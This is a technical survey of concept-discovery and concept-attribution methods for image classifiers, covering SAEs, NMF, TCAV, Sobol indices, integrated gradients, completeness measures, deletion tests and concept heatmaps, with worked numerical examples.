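MCD's concepts can be difficult for people to tell apart. Its 2025 successor, HU-MCD, tries to fix this by starting from segments that already look meaningful. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues divided 400 pictures per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. They kept the finest division available, using masks that covered at least 1% of the picture.

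They then had to run irregular segments through a ResNet-50 without ACE's grey filling and stretching, so they passed the picture and its mask through the network together and discarded activations that depended only on the hidden area. They applied the mask after the first convolution so that the activations kept information from a narrow strip around each segment. Without that strip, a closely cut tyre could lose its outline. They then applied MCD's grouping and PCA to the resulting activations, and used the average number of segments per picture to set the number of concepts.

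On 500 test images, removing or restoring HU-MCD's concepts in order of importance generally changed accuracy faster than with ACE's or MCD's concepts. Participants also found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise. One concept for "tailed frog" was human hands, much like the fingers that helped BagNet recognise tench.

The segments may make the concepts look clearer than they are in the network's own representation. Like ACE, HU-MCD divides pictures without using the classifier. Its segments come from the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on masks that people annotated and so tends to produce divisions that make sense to people. If the classifier responds to half a wheel plus the shadow beneath it, HU-MCD may never test that combination as a single concept.

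### Blocks of directions

MCD finds a few subspaces for the pictures someone has chosen. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to large dictionaries. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each and keep or discard each whole block according to the length of its coefficient vector.

One of their three versions shrinks each block's coefficients z by a threshold θ:

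new z = max(1 − θ / ‖z‖, 0) × z

If a block has coefficients (3, 4), its length is 5, and a threshold of 1 reduces them to (2.4, 3.2), which shortens the block but keeps its direction. A block with coefficients (0.3, 0.4) becomes zero because its length, 0.5, is below the threshold. The other two versions simply keep the longest blocks.

The researchers first tested this on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, including circles, spheres and single directions. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variation the block recovered. The three versions recovered 93 to 97%, close to the maximum possible 99%, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The test puts SAEs at a disadvantage because a single direction cannot trace a circle, though several together might. But it does show that an SAE splits such a concept between entries and does not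 record that they belong together.

In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, most concepts needed two to four dimensions. A block for "rabbit face" represented the nose and the eyes at different places within it. Other blocks captured lighting and shadows. In GoogLeNet, earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles. The new analysis showed that they all read from one continuous set of curves.

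In a class explanation, this could replace a list of near-duplicates with one concept and a position within it. Otherwise, a ranking might show six curve detectors, each of minor importance, even though curves as a group matter a lot. However, someone has to work out what the positions in a block mean as well as name the block.

### Concepts that break up across an image

SAEs can also split a concept between patches. One entry covers most of a lawn except for a hole in the middle, where a different entry is active instead. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the loss, which adds up an error and a penalty calculated separately for each patch. Shuffling the patches would not change the total, so the loss does not favour a connected region over scattered pieces.

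The loss in effect treats neighbouring patches as independent, but the researchers show that they are not. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than an equal number of random patches from the same image did. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every depth of the network.

Their method, Spatial-SAE, divides each coefficient into a smooth part and a local part. It penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches:

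penalty = Σ w(i, j) ‖s(i) − s(j)‖²

Here s(i) is the list of smooth coefficients at patch i, and w(i, j) is the weight of the link between neighbours i and j. If a concept has coefficients of 1, 1, 0 and 1 along a row of four patches, and each link has a weight of 1, the penalty is 2. Changing the 0 to 1 reduces the penalty to zero. The local part instead favours coefficients that differ between neighbours, so it can represent edges and small objects.

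On synthetic data with known concepts, this method recovered the concepts better than standard SAEs did in 288 of 300 settings. The test favoured the method, because the researchers generated the data from the same combination of smooth and local parts that the method assumes. On real DINOv2 activations, the concepts became more region-shaped and matched human-recognisable ones better for all four types of SAE the researchers tried.

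The drawback was a less accurate reconstruction, mainly of fine spatial detail, which the researchers believe does not contain concepts. The border concepts in the 32,000-entry dictionary are a reason to doubt this, because they follow thin outlines. So is the pinhole in a metal part, which might occupy a single patch. The local part may preserve such concepts, and testing it on a set of known borders would show whether it does.

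Splitting a concept into several entries can distort the ranking of concepts for a class, even if each entry is accurate. Suppose grass adds 3 to a logit, but the SAE divides it into three entries that add 1 each. A fence that adds 1.5 would then rank first.

### Comparing discovered concepts with human ones

Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so reconstruction cannot identify the right one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest using human-chosen concepts as a partial check. A concept bottleneck model learns a direction for each of its labelled concepts, and the check is whether a few SAE directions can add up to each of those directions.

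The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all vectors made by adding its directions in non-negative amounts. If stripes are (2, 1, 0) and grass is (0, 0, 1), the cone contains (2, 1, 1), which is one unit of each, but not (2, 1, −1), which would require subtracting grass. If a bottleneck model's direction for "striped" lies inside the SAE's cone, the SAE can express that human concept.

When a dictionary is large, a concept can lie inside its cone by chance. Once there are well over twice as many random directions as channels, their cone almost certainly contains every possible vector, and an SAE with 32,000 directions for DINOv2's 768 channels is far past that point. The number of directions needed to build the concept is therefore more informative than whether the concept lies in the cone. Rocchi and colleagues measure this number along with coverage, the alignment of the directions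 and how well the coefficients agree, and they argue that no single measure is sufficient. They report that SAEs recover the human concepts best at intermediate sparsity.

The check can show that a dictionary lacks something obvious. If "striped" needs 200 entries, an explanation of "zebra" from that dictionary will probably be hard to read. A poor match could also mean that the network does not represent the concept as people do. Like CAVs, the bottleneck directions come from fitting labels, so the classifier may not use them.

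### When clustering rebuilds activations better

SAEs do not always reconstruct activations well. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) compared them with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits clusters in two. The comparison covered eight layers of a ResNet-50, and each dictionary had eight times as many concepts as its layer had channels. The reconstruction error was the length of the difference between the original and reconstructed activations, divided by the length of the original activations. K-means had the lower error in the first six layers, and the SAE had the lower error in the last two.

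In the first six layers, the errors were 0.37 to 0.69 for k-means and 1.25 to 1.90 for the SAE. An error above 1 is worse than replacing every activation with zero, so those SAEs evidently failed, and we can learn little from them about what a well-trained SAE could do. The dataset had 50,000 activations per layer. If the SAEs trained only on those, they had a tiny fraction of the data used for DINOv2.

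The methods also computed their coefficients differently. The SAE used its encoder, while the k-means method used cluster centres as directions and solved an optimisation problem to find the best sparse mix of them for each activation. This use of k-means is much more flexible than ACE's clustering. Solving the same optimisation problem with the SAE's directions would show whether the directions or the encoder were at fault.

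In the last layer, where most class explanations start, the SAE's error was 0.48 and k-means' was 0.51. The SAE used about 143 of its 16,384 concepts at each position and k-means used about 105, so neither describes a patch with only a few concepts. The researchers chose k-means for tracing concepts from layer to layer, partly because each centre is an average of real activations that people can inspect. For the class "grasshopper", the top k-means concepts showed antennae, eyes and bodies, while the SAE's were harder to connect to the insect. The researchers present this one class only as an illustration.

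The result is easier to reconcile with archetypal SAEs than with ordinary ones, because archetypal SAEs also build their directions from k-means centres. They keep the SAE's fast encoder.

### Dictionaries that do not depend on the model

Each of these dictionaries describes one layer of one network, so its entries cannot be compared directly with those of another network. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) introduces DictXAI, which applies its dictionary to the input image instead. It describes the image as a sum of predefined patterns, such as short edges with known positions, angles and sizes.

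It first finds the coefficients α that minimise

½ ‖x − Σ α(j) d(j)‖² + λ Σ |α(j)|

where each d(j) is a pattern made of pixels. It then adds whatever the patterns missed as one extra entry, so that the network receives the original image and makes exactly the same prediction. Finally, it divides the prediction among the entries with an ordinary attribution method. The simplest one subtracts a pattern from the image and records how much the output changes:

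R(j) = f(x) − f(x − α(j) d(j))

The extra entry also needs a score, because the explanation covers very little if most of the prediction depends on what the patterns left out.

The researchers compared two dictionaries on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A dictionary of 800 patterns learned from the digits had a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for a dictionary of about 10,000 edge patterns defined by a formula. Each pattern defined by the formula has a clear meaning, such as a 45-degree edge near the top, but that dictionary fits the digits less well even with over 12 times as many patterns.

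The approach can explain two classifiers using the same dictionary of concepts. If one recognises a 7 mainly by its horizontal stroke and the other by its diagonal, the difference cannot be due to the use of different dictionaries. The approach also suits signals that are sums of known components, such as the spectrum of a chemical mixture.

Photographs are harder because a wheel can appear in any position, size or colour. A dictionary of pixel patterns would need a separate entry for each version, while a trained network may represent many versions with similar activations. For a class such as "police van", DictXAI could show which edges or image artefacts affected the score, but someone would still have to work out which ones formed a wheel.

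## Measuring how much each concept contributes to a class

A concept can account for much of a network's activations and still barely affect the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed with grass. A dictionary may need a "grass" direction to rebuild the activations, even though the network could recognise the dog without it. Methods such as NMF find patterns that recur in the activations without accounting for how much weight the head gives to each one. Through confirmation bias, anyone who recognises grass in the crops can easily assume that it is a reason for the prediction, and an importance score tests that assumption.

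### Contributions at the last layer

If only a weighted sum follows the layer, the score takes a few lines of arithmetic. The crop of a zebra standing in grass had activations (4, 2, 1), which NMF split into 2 units of stripes, (2, 1, 0), and 1 unit of grass, (0, 0, 1). Suppose the class weights are now (1, 0.5, −0.2). Each concept contributes its coefficient times its weight, which is the dot product of its direction with the class weights:

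stripes: 2 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 2 × 2.5 = 5.0

grass: 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2

The contributions sum to a logit of 4.8 before the constant is added. In the lawn patch, (0, 0, 3), grass is the only active concept, but it lowers the logit by only 0.6.

ICE calculates contributions this way. At an earlier layer, where a concept's weight can vary between pictures, Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight by moving the activations slightly forwards and backwards along the concept direction and averaging the rate of change in the logit over all positions and pictures. This average can be misleading, because a concept that raises the logit in half the pictures and lowers it equally in the other half would get a weight of zero.

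At the last layer, TCAV scores can only be 0 or 1, because the gradient is the same for every picture. Here stripes score 1 and grass scores 0. Grass would still score 0 if its weight were −200, because the score depends only on the weight's sign.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) interpret TCAV as a measure of how necessary a concept is. They average the sensitivities instead of counting signs, and prove that the result is close to the concept's average strength in the pictures that the model assigns to the class. The proof guarantees an error below 0.1 only if the activations of every picture in the class lie within about 3 degrees of the class weights. Otherwise, the two quantities can be very different. If every zebra photograph contained grass, the average strength of grass would be high even if the model gave it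 a weight near zero.

### When the contributions depend on the scoring rule

At an earlier layer, the effect of one concept can depend on its own strength and on the other concepts present. Fel and colleagues score concepts with the same methods that produce heatmaps, using coefficients in place of pixels. If G(u) is the logit that the head computes from activations rebuilt with the coefficients u, the main scores for concept i are:

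- The gradient, ∂G/∂u(i), which is the rate at which the logit changes with the coefficient.
- Gradient times input, u(i) × ∂G/∂u(i).
- Occlusion, which is G(u) minus the logit after setting u(i) to zero.
- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline u′ to u and multiplies the average by the change in the coefficient.
- The total Sobol index, which measures how much of the logit's variation depends on the concept when all the coefficients vary at random.
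- The Shapley value, which is the average change in the logit when the concept joins the others, taken over every possible order of adding them.

The formula for integrated gradients is

IG(i) = (u(i) − u′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂u(i) at [u′ + α(u − u′)] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture's own coefficients. Fel's team set the baseline to zero, meaning that no concept is present, and approximate the integral with 30 points.

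For the Sobol index, each coefficient is multiplied by a random number M between 0 and 1, which gives the logit Y = G(u × M). The index is

S(i) = E[Var(Y | every M except M(i))] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, after fixing all the other concepts.

The table compares the scores on the zebra crop and on an invented police van. In the van example, the tyres and the logo each have a coefficient of 1, and the logit is their sum, capped at 1, so either concept alone gives the full logit.

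| Score | Stripes | Grass | Tyres | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Most of the rules give the same scores for the zebra, whose logit is a plain sum. For the van, three of them give both concepts a score of zero, although removing both would reduce the logit to zero. The gradient is zero because the logit has reached its cap and small changes no longer affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of this shape to argue against plain gradients. Occlusion fails because the logo keeps the logit at 1 when the tyres are removed.

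Integrated gradients avoids both problems because the line from the baseline passes through the region where the logit was still rising. Its scores always add up to the difference between the logit and its baseline value, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness (most papers on concepts use the word for something else, described below). They also require that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores. A concept method can't guarantee this, because the networks may have different activations and therefore different dictionaries.

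Sobol indices need more careful interpretation than the other scores. They have no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 5 gets the same index as one that raises it by 5. With a linear head, they are also proportional to the square of the contribution, so a concept that contributes half as much as another gets a quarter of the index. A bar chart of Sobol indices so makes the leading concept look more dominant than it is. For the van, the indices for tyres and logo add up to 1.2 because both include the variation that the two concepts produce jointly. Fel and colleagues still chose Sobol indices for CRAFT, because gradients in large networks are noisy and become noisier further from the output.

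Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree too. In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) point out that a guitar's strings are an important concept, but a model also needs the body to tell a guitar from a violin. Suppose the logit equals the smaller of two coefficients, 1 for the strings and 3 for the body. Integrated gradients gives the strings all the credit, because their coefficient is the smaller one at every point on the line. Shapley values give each concept 0.5, and occlusion gives each 1. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call a preference between the first two results "somewhat subjective".

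Integrated gradients has been proved to be the only method in its family that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs strengthen the case for the method but rest on assumptions, since each one fixes in advance which kinds of method and path are eligible. This matters in the guitar example, where a reader who wants to know what would happen without the body needs occlusion, even though its scores add up to twice the logit.

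Another option is to build a network in which the concepts' contributions at any layer add up to the class's logit. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses B-cos layers, which multiply their input by weights that depend on that input and add no constants. It also inserts a sparse autoencoder and passes only its reconstruction to the later layers. For any one picture, each logit is then a weighted sum of concepts. In one example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

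Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform the usual approximate scores. However, removing the yellow would change the weights, so the logit would not necessarily fall by 4.3%. The approach also works only for networks built this way, whereas the other scores apply to existing networks.

### Completeness, and concepts that matter only together

The scores above rank the concepts in a dictionary but do not show whether the dictionary is missing something. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. They therefore measure how accurate the network would be if it had only the concepts to work with:

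completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

To get the accuracy from concepts, the method measures how closely each part of a picture matches each concept direction and sets weak matches to zero. It then trains a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the matches back into activations, which it passes to the classifier's original head. If a classifier with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate and the concept version is 70% accurate, completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.75.

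Yeh and colleagues illustrate the measure with the logical function XOR. With two concepts, a network outputs "yes" if a picture contains stripes or grass but not both. Each concept appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other.

| Stripes | Grass | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no |
| present | absent | yes |
| absent | present | yes |
| present | present | no |

Someone who knows only whether stripes are present can do no better than guess the class, so "stripes" alone has a completeness of 0. "Grass" alone also has a completeness of 0, but the two concepts together have a completeness of 1. The same happens with more concepts, where knowing all but one is no better than knowing none.

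First-order scores, which measure the effect of changing one concept slightly, can miss this entirely. A smooth version of the function is G = s + t − 2st, where s stands for stripes and t for grass. Its gradient with respect to stripes is 1 − 2t, which is +1 for the half of the "yes" pictures that contain only stripes and −1 for the half that contain only grass. The TCAV score for stripes is therefore 0.5, which counts as no consistent effect in TCAV's significance test.

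Like completeness, the total Sobol index detects the interaction. In a picture with both stripes and grass, each concept has a total Sobol index of 1 because all of the variation comes from the two acting together. Completeness can also reveal that concepts are missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary had no entry for grass, completeness would be 0, revealing a gap that no score for stripes would show.

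The measure has a weakness as a description of the network because it uses accuracy on the true labels. If the concept version correctly classified the photograph of the astronaut, its completeness would rise, even though the original network classified the photograph as "shovel". Feng and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own predictions as the labels.

They also describe the simplest case, with two classes and one concept that is either present or absent. The best way to guess the model's prediction is to choose the more common one among pictures with the concept, and do the same for pictures without it. If the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of striped pictures and 10% of the others, this strategy is right 90% of the time. They interpret completeness as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction.

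### Dividing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness of a set of concepts among its members. With m concepts and η for completeness, the score for concept i is

s(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the concepts in a set S come before the concept being scored, and the second is the completeness that this concept adds to S. In the XOR example, whichever concept comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each scores 0.5. If two concepts duplicate each other and either alone gives a completeness of 0.8, each scores 0.4.

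A concept's score for one class is calculated using only the pictures of that class. A test of this on Inception-V3 used photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The search was for 70 concepts, and 53 were left after near-duplicates were removed. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The method used to find the concepts also had the highest completeness of those compared, but this is partly expected, since it optimises for completeness.

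A concept with a high ConceptSHAP score adds information that the others lack, but a concept with a lower score may change the output more. In a film-review classifier, four concepts gave a completeness of 0.97, and two of them consisted mostly of negative phrases. The one with blunt criticism, such as "worst" and "awful", had a ConceptSHAP score of 0.280, and the one with milder complaints scored 0.306. When the researchers added typical phrases from each concept to the end of the test reviews, the blunt phrases lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. The researchers suggest that the milder concept scored higher because it helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt one does not explain.

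The scores for the four concepts are probably estimates, because they add up to 0.90 and exact Shapley values would add up to 0.97. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the dictionary grows, because every subset of concepts needs its own completeness score. Four concepts have 16 subsets, while 53 have about 9 quadrillion.

Li and colleagues reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial time by considering only an image segment's neighbours, meaning segments next to it or similar to it in content. This may miss interactions between distant, dissimilar parts. They compute a score for each picture and then average over the class, because a class-level method gives "steering wheel" the same importance for every picture of a car, including those where no steering wheel is visible.

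### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers compare scoring rules using concept deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they set the concept coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked concept, and record the logit after each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly, so the area under the logit curve is small. In an insertion test, they start with every coefficient at zero and restore them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the logit rise quickly.

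For the zebra crop, deleting stripes and then grass gives logits of 4.8, −0.2 and 0, which average about 1.5. Deleting grass first gives 4.8, 5.0 and 0, which average about 3.3, so the ranking with stripes first correctly scores better on the test.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran both tests on more than 100,000 images and got steeper curves when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV scores. The result held when they replaced NMF with other factorisations. Sobol indices would easily do better at the last layer, where TCAV scores are all 0 or 1 and many concepts tie.

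Some researchers also use the tests to compare dictionaries. *FACE* records accuracy instead of the logit and reports the area above the deletion curve, so a higher score is better in that paper. On rabbit pictures in a ResNet-34, the most important concept was the head for CRAFT and the fur on the body for *FACE*. Both rankings used Sobol indices, so the disagreement comes from the dictionaries. A claim such as "the head matters most" therefore depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary.

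*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the test. Its method, LAD, takes the coefficients from a model that connects medical images with text and learns only the directions. The researchers compared LAD with three other methods on a network that recognises eye diseases from retinal photographs.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
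| ICE | 0.455 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CRAFT | 0.850 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FACE | 0.863 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LAD | 0.954 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The four methods perform equally well on accuracy and insertion, and differ only on deletion. In a further experiment, replacing LAD's fixed coefficients with ordinary NMF coefficients left accuracy unchanged but lowered the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. Insertion probably fails to distinguish the methods because restoring one strong concept is enough to bring back the correct class.

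A dictionary can also get a high deletion score without explaining anything. If a single "zebra" concept contained everything relevant to the class, deleting it would remove all the evidence at once. The PCA variant in the MCD experiments came close to this, since accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was deleted. Deletion scores are therefore most useful for comparing rankings of the concepts in the same dictionary.

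Deletion also creates inputs that the network may never have processed before. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes this problem in tests that remove part of the input. One of these tests, ROAR, showed that the drop in the score combines the importance of the missing content with the effect of the unfamiliar input. ROAR retrains the model to separate the two. Zeroing coefficients causes the same problem inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it less serious for linear models, which are too simple to behave strangely when given an unusual combination, and this is another advantage of working at the last layer.

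### Why four methods are optimal at the last layer

Fel and colleagues prove that at the layer just before the final weighted sum, no ranking of concepts can do better on deletion or insertion than those from gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion or RISE. RISE masks concepts at random and scores each concept by the average logit over the masks that leave it untouched.

The proof relies on the logit being a sum with one term per concept. Removing stripes lowers the logit by 5.0, whether or not grass has already been removed. Removing concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest therefore gives the lowest possible logit after each removal. The formal proof uses matroids, mathematical structures in which always taking the largest remaining item leads to the best overall set.

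Any method that ranks concepts by their contributions is therefore optimal, even if its scores measure something else. With no constant, RISE gives stripes a score of 4.9 and grass 2.3. The order is right, but a reader might conclude from the positive score that grass supports the class, when it lowers the logit. The appendix to the proof also gives integrated gradients as half the contribution. This looks like a mistake, since the scores would then add up to only half the logit, but it does not affect the ranking.

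The plain gradient is not on the list because it doesn't account for how strongly a concept is present. A concept with a weight of 3 and a coefficient of 0.1 would rank above stripes, although removing it would lower the logit by only 0.3. Sobol indices are not on the list either, because they square the contributions and so can rank a strongly negative concept first. If every contribution is positive, squaring doesn't change the order, so Sobol indices are also optimal.

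The same four methods also score perfectly on a third test, which removes random groups of concepts and measures the correlation between each group's total importance and the fall in the logit. Experiments on ResNet-50 agree with the theory in one respect, because all three tests gave the best results near the end of the network.

The theorem proves optimality only for a given dictionary and for the logit of the rebuilt activations. It also applies to one picture at a time, so a single ranking for the whole class may not be the best for every picture. A lower logit does not always change the predicted class. For example, removing "wheel" might lower the logits for "police van" and "ambulance" by 5 each, which would not change which of the two is higher.

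### From reconstruction error to attribution error

Scores describe the classifier that runs on rebuilt activations, so their value depends on how closely it matches the original. Kůr and colleagues connect four kinds of error, each of them an average over pictures (the root of the mean squared difference):

- Reconstruction error compares the rebuilt activations with the original ones.
- Fidelity error compares the outputs of the head on the rebuilt activations with the original outputs.
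- Completeness error compares the original outputs with the best prediction that any function could make from the coefficients.
- Attribution error compares the original logit with the sum of the concept scores and a baseline, which is the logit when every coefficient is zero.

Their first result is

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. For the single logit in the zebra example, it is the length of the weight vector (1, 0.5, −0.2), or about 1.14. If the rebuilt activations are off by 0.1, the logit is off by at most about 0.114. The first inequality holds because one way to predict the outputs from the coefficients is to rebuild the activations and run the head on them, and the best way cannot be worse than that.

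The second result is

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

Additivity error is the gap between the sum of the scores, including the baseline, and the logit that the head computes from the rebuilt activations. In the police van example, occlusion gives both concepts a score of zero while the logit is 1, so the gap is 1. At the last layer, with a linear decoder, the logit is a sum, so occlusion, gradient times input and insertion (the change from adding one concept to the baseline) give the same scores, with no additivity error. Any remaining attribution error is fidelity error.

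Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with five ways of finding concepts. Four of them (k-means, NMF, PCA and a sparse autoencoder) rebuild activations by adding up directions, and the fifth uses a nonlinear decoder. For each of three random seeds, they used 25,000 ImageNet pictures, half to fit the concepts and half to measure the errors. Every bound held, but some were loose. Just before the final weighted sum, fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound. One step earlier, before the network averages over positions, it was about a tenth.

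Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the head is not very sensitive to, while L is set by the direction it is most sensitive to. Averaging over the 49 positions also cancelled some of the error. An explanation can therefore be good despite a large reconstruction error, although the bound then guarantees little.

Completeness error cannot be measured exactly, because that would require trying every function. Training alternative heads on the coefficients reduced the error by at most about 9%. This suggests the original head already extracts most of the information in the coefficients, unless there is a much better function that the training did not find.

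The attribution bound was of little use with the nonlinear decoder. In one configuration, it allowed an error of about 2,300 when the actual error was about 7. The bound depends on how sharply the decoder and head can curve, which is hard to estimate and can be far greater in theory than on real images. None of these results applies to TCAV, because it has no decoder to rebuild activations from its concepts.

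None of these four errors measures whether the concepts make sense to people. Treating each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels as a concept would reduce all four to zero at the last layer, but the explanation would be a list of numbers for channels that have no names.

### Prevalence and reliability

A score for the whole class can hide differences between pictures. Fel and colleagues therefore calculate the importance of every concept in each picture separately, using NMF and integrated gradients at the last layer, and record which concept is most important. They then compute each concept's prevalence, which is based on how often it ranks first, and its reliability, which is the network's accuracy on the pictures where it ranks first.

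The class "lemon" had four main concepts: the texture of the peel, the wedge shape of a cut lemon, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. The peel contributed most in 90% of the pictures. When the pile contributed most, the network was right only 40% of the time. An average importance score would not have shown how difficult these pictures were.

The same method can suggest why the network makes mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon, apparently because of the similar peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge-like shape. Fel's team also arrange the pictures on a map by their importance scores, so pictures classified for similar reasons appear close together even if their activations differ.

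Prevalence counts only the concept that contributes most to each picture, so it can exaggerate small differences. If the peel contributed 5.0 and the wedge 4.9 in every picture, the peel would have a prevalence of 100% and the wedge 0%. Their average contributions would show that the two matter almost equally, so it makes sense to report both measures.

Reliability is a correlation, so it does not identify the cause of the errors. Pictures with piles of fruit may be hard because they also contain oranges or because each lemon is small, and the network might do no better if it relied on another concept. The 40% is also based on at most a tenth of the lemon pictures, since the peel ranked first in the rest.

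## Locating and naming a discovered concept

A discovery method returns each concept as a list of numbers, and people give it a name, such as "ski pants". To name a concept, someone first has to see which pictures contain it and where. A wrong name is easy to miss because it usually fits the pictures shown.

### Real and synthetic examples

The simplest way to show a concept is to display the crops with the highest coefficients, as CRAFT does. ICE has a coefficient for every position, so it can also mark the region. Zhang and colleagues pick the pictures with the highest average coefficient, rescale each concept's map to run from 0 to 1, and highlight only the values above 0.5. Coefficients of 0, 2, 3 and 8 become 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 1, so only the last position is highlighted. Coefficients of 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08 would give the same result if rescaled separately. This matters little in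 pictures chosen because the concept is strong, but in a new picture the highlight could mark a concept that is barely present.

Real pictures always contain other things too. A synthetic image avoids this by starting from the concept direction v. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image x to maximise

(h(x) · v) × cos(h(x), v) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that discourages unnatural images. The cosine is there because the dot product alone would ignore unrelated activations. With the stripes direction (2, 1, 0), activations of (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 10) both have a dot product of 10. Multiplying by the cosine leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second, which is mostly grass, to about 4.

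Fel and colleagues made such images for CRAFT's concepts and found that they resembled the top crops. But Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) warn in *LINE* that the gradient-based optimisation used to make such images often exploits artefacts that raise the activation but mean nothing to a viewer. They instead use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of a named thing. These pictures look more natural, but often activate the network less than those from one of the gradient-based methods they tested.

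### CRAFT's concept heatmaps

CRAFT averages the activations over all positions, so it has no map of coefficients to display. To find where a concept occurs, Fel's team compute how its coefficient u would change with each pixel. The chain rule splits this into two parts:

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a × ∂a/∂x

Here a stands for the activations. The second part is ordinary backpropagation through the network. The first is harder to compute because the coefficients solve an optimisation problem, non-negative least squares, and no single formula gives them.

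The pseudo-inverse, a matrix that converts activations directly into the coefficients with the smallest squared error, is a shortcut that doesn't enforce the rule that coefficients can't be negative. Take the two mixed directions from the earlier example, (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3), and a patch with activations (2, 1, 0). The pseudo-inverse gives coefficients of 0.6 and −0.2, while non-negative least squares gives 0.48 and 0. The gradients also differ. Raising the third channel by a small amount lowers the first coefficient by 0.2 times that amount under the pseudo-inverse, but raises it by about 0.05 times that amount under non-negative least squares. A heatmap based on the pseudo-inverse would therefore show some pixels as evidence against a concept that they weakly support.

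Implicit differentiation gets the right gradient without retracing the solver's steps. At the solution, each concept meets one of two conditions. Either its coefficient is positive and no small change would reduce the error, or its coefficient is zero and raising it would not help. These conditions can be written as F(u, a) = 0. If the activations change slightly, the coefficients have to change so that F stays at zero, which gives

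∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂a

In the example, the second coefficient stays at zero. The first coefficient, u, satisfies d · (a − u d) = 0, with d = (4, 2, 1), so its gradient with respect to a is d / (d · d) = (4, 2, 1) / 21. The third entry, 1/21, rounds to the 0.05 above.

With this gradient, any gradient-based heatmap method can explain a concept's coefficient instead of a class score. Occlusion needs no gradient, because it covers part of the picture and solves for the coefficients again. Both approaches map which parts of the picture made the concept appear, but a separate importance score is needed to measure whether the concept affected the class.

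### Starting from the class score

Concept relevance propagation, the method behind the northern flicker example, addresses both questions. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the activations of the last layer, then divides each share among the activations that produced it, and continues back to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues modify this process by keeping only the share of one concept, usually a single channel, at a chosen layer and setting the other shares to zero before continuing to the pixels.

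With class weights of (1, 0.5, −0.2), the zebra patch (4, 2, 1) has shares of 4, 1 and −0.2. Keeping only the first share produces a heatmap of the pixels behind those 4 points of the logit. Achtibat's team also choose example pictures by how much of the score passes through a channel, whereas most methods choose them by how active the channel is. A strongly active channel that doesn't affect the class score would therefore supply no examples.

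In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim and colleagues object that these maps depend on the logit and so give fragmented, class-specific views. The objection is fair if the goal is to catalogue everything a network encodes, but the dependence on the class is useful for explaining a single prediction.

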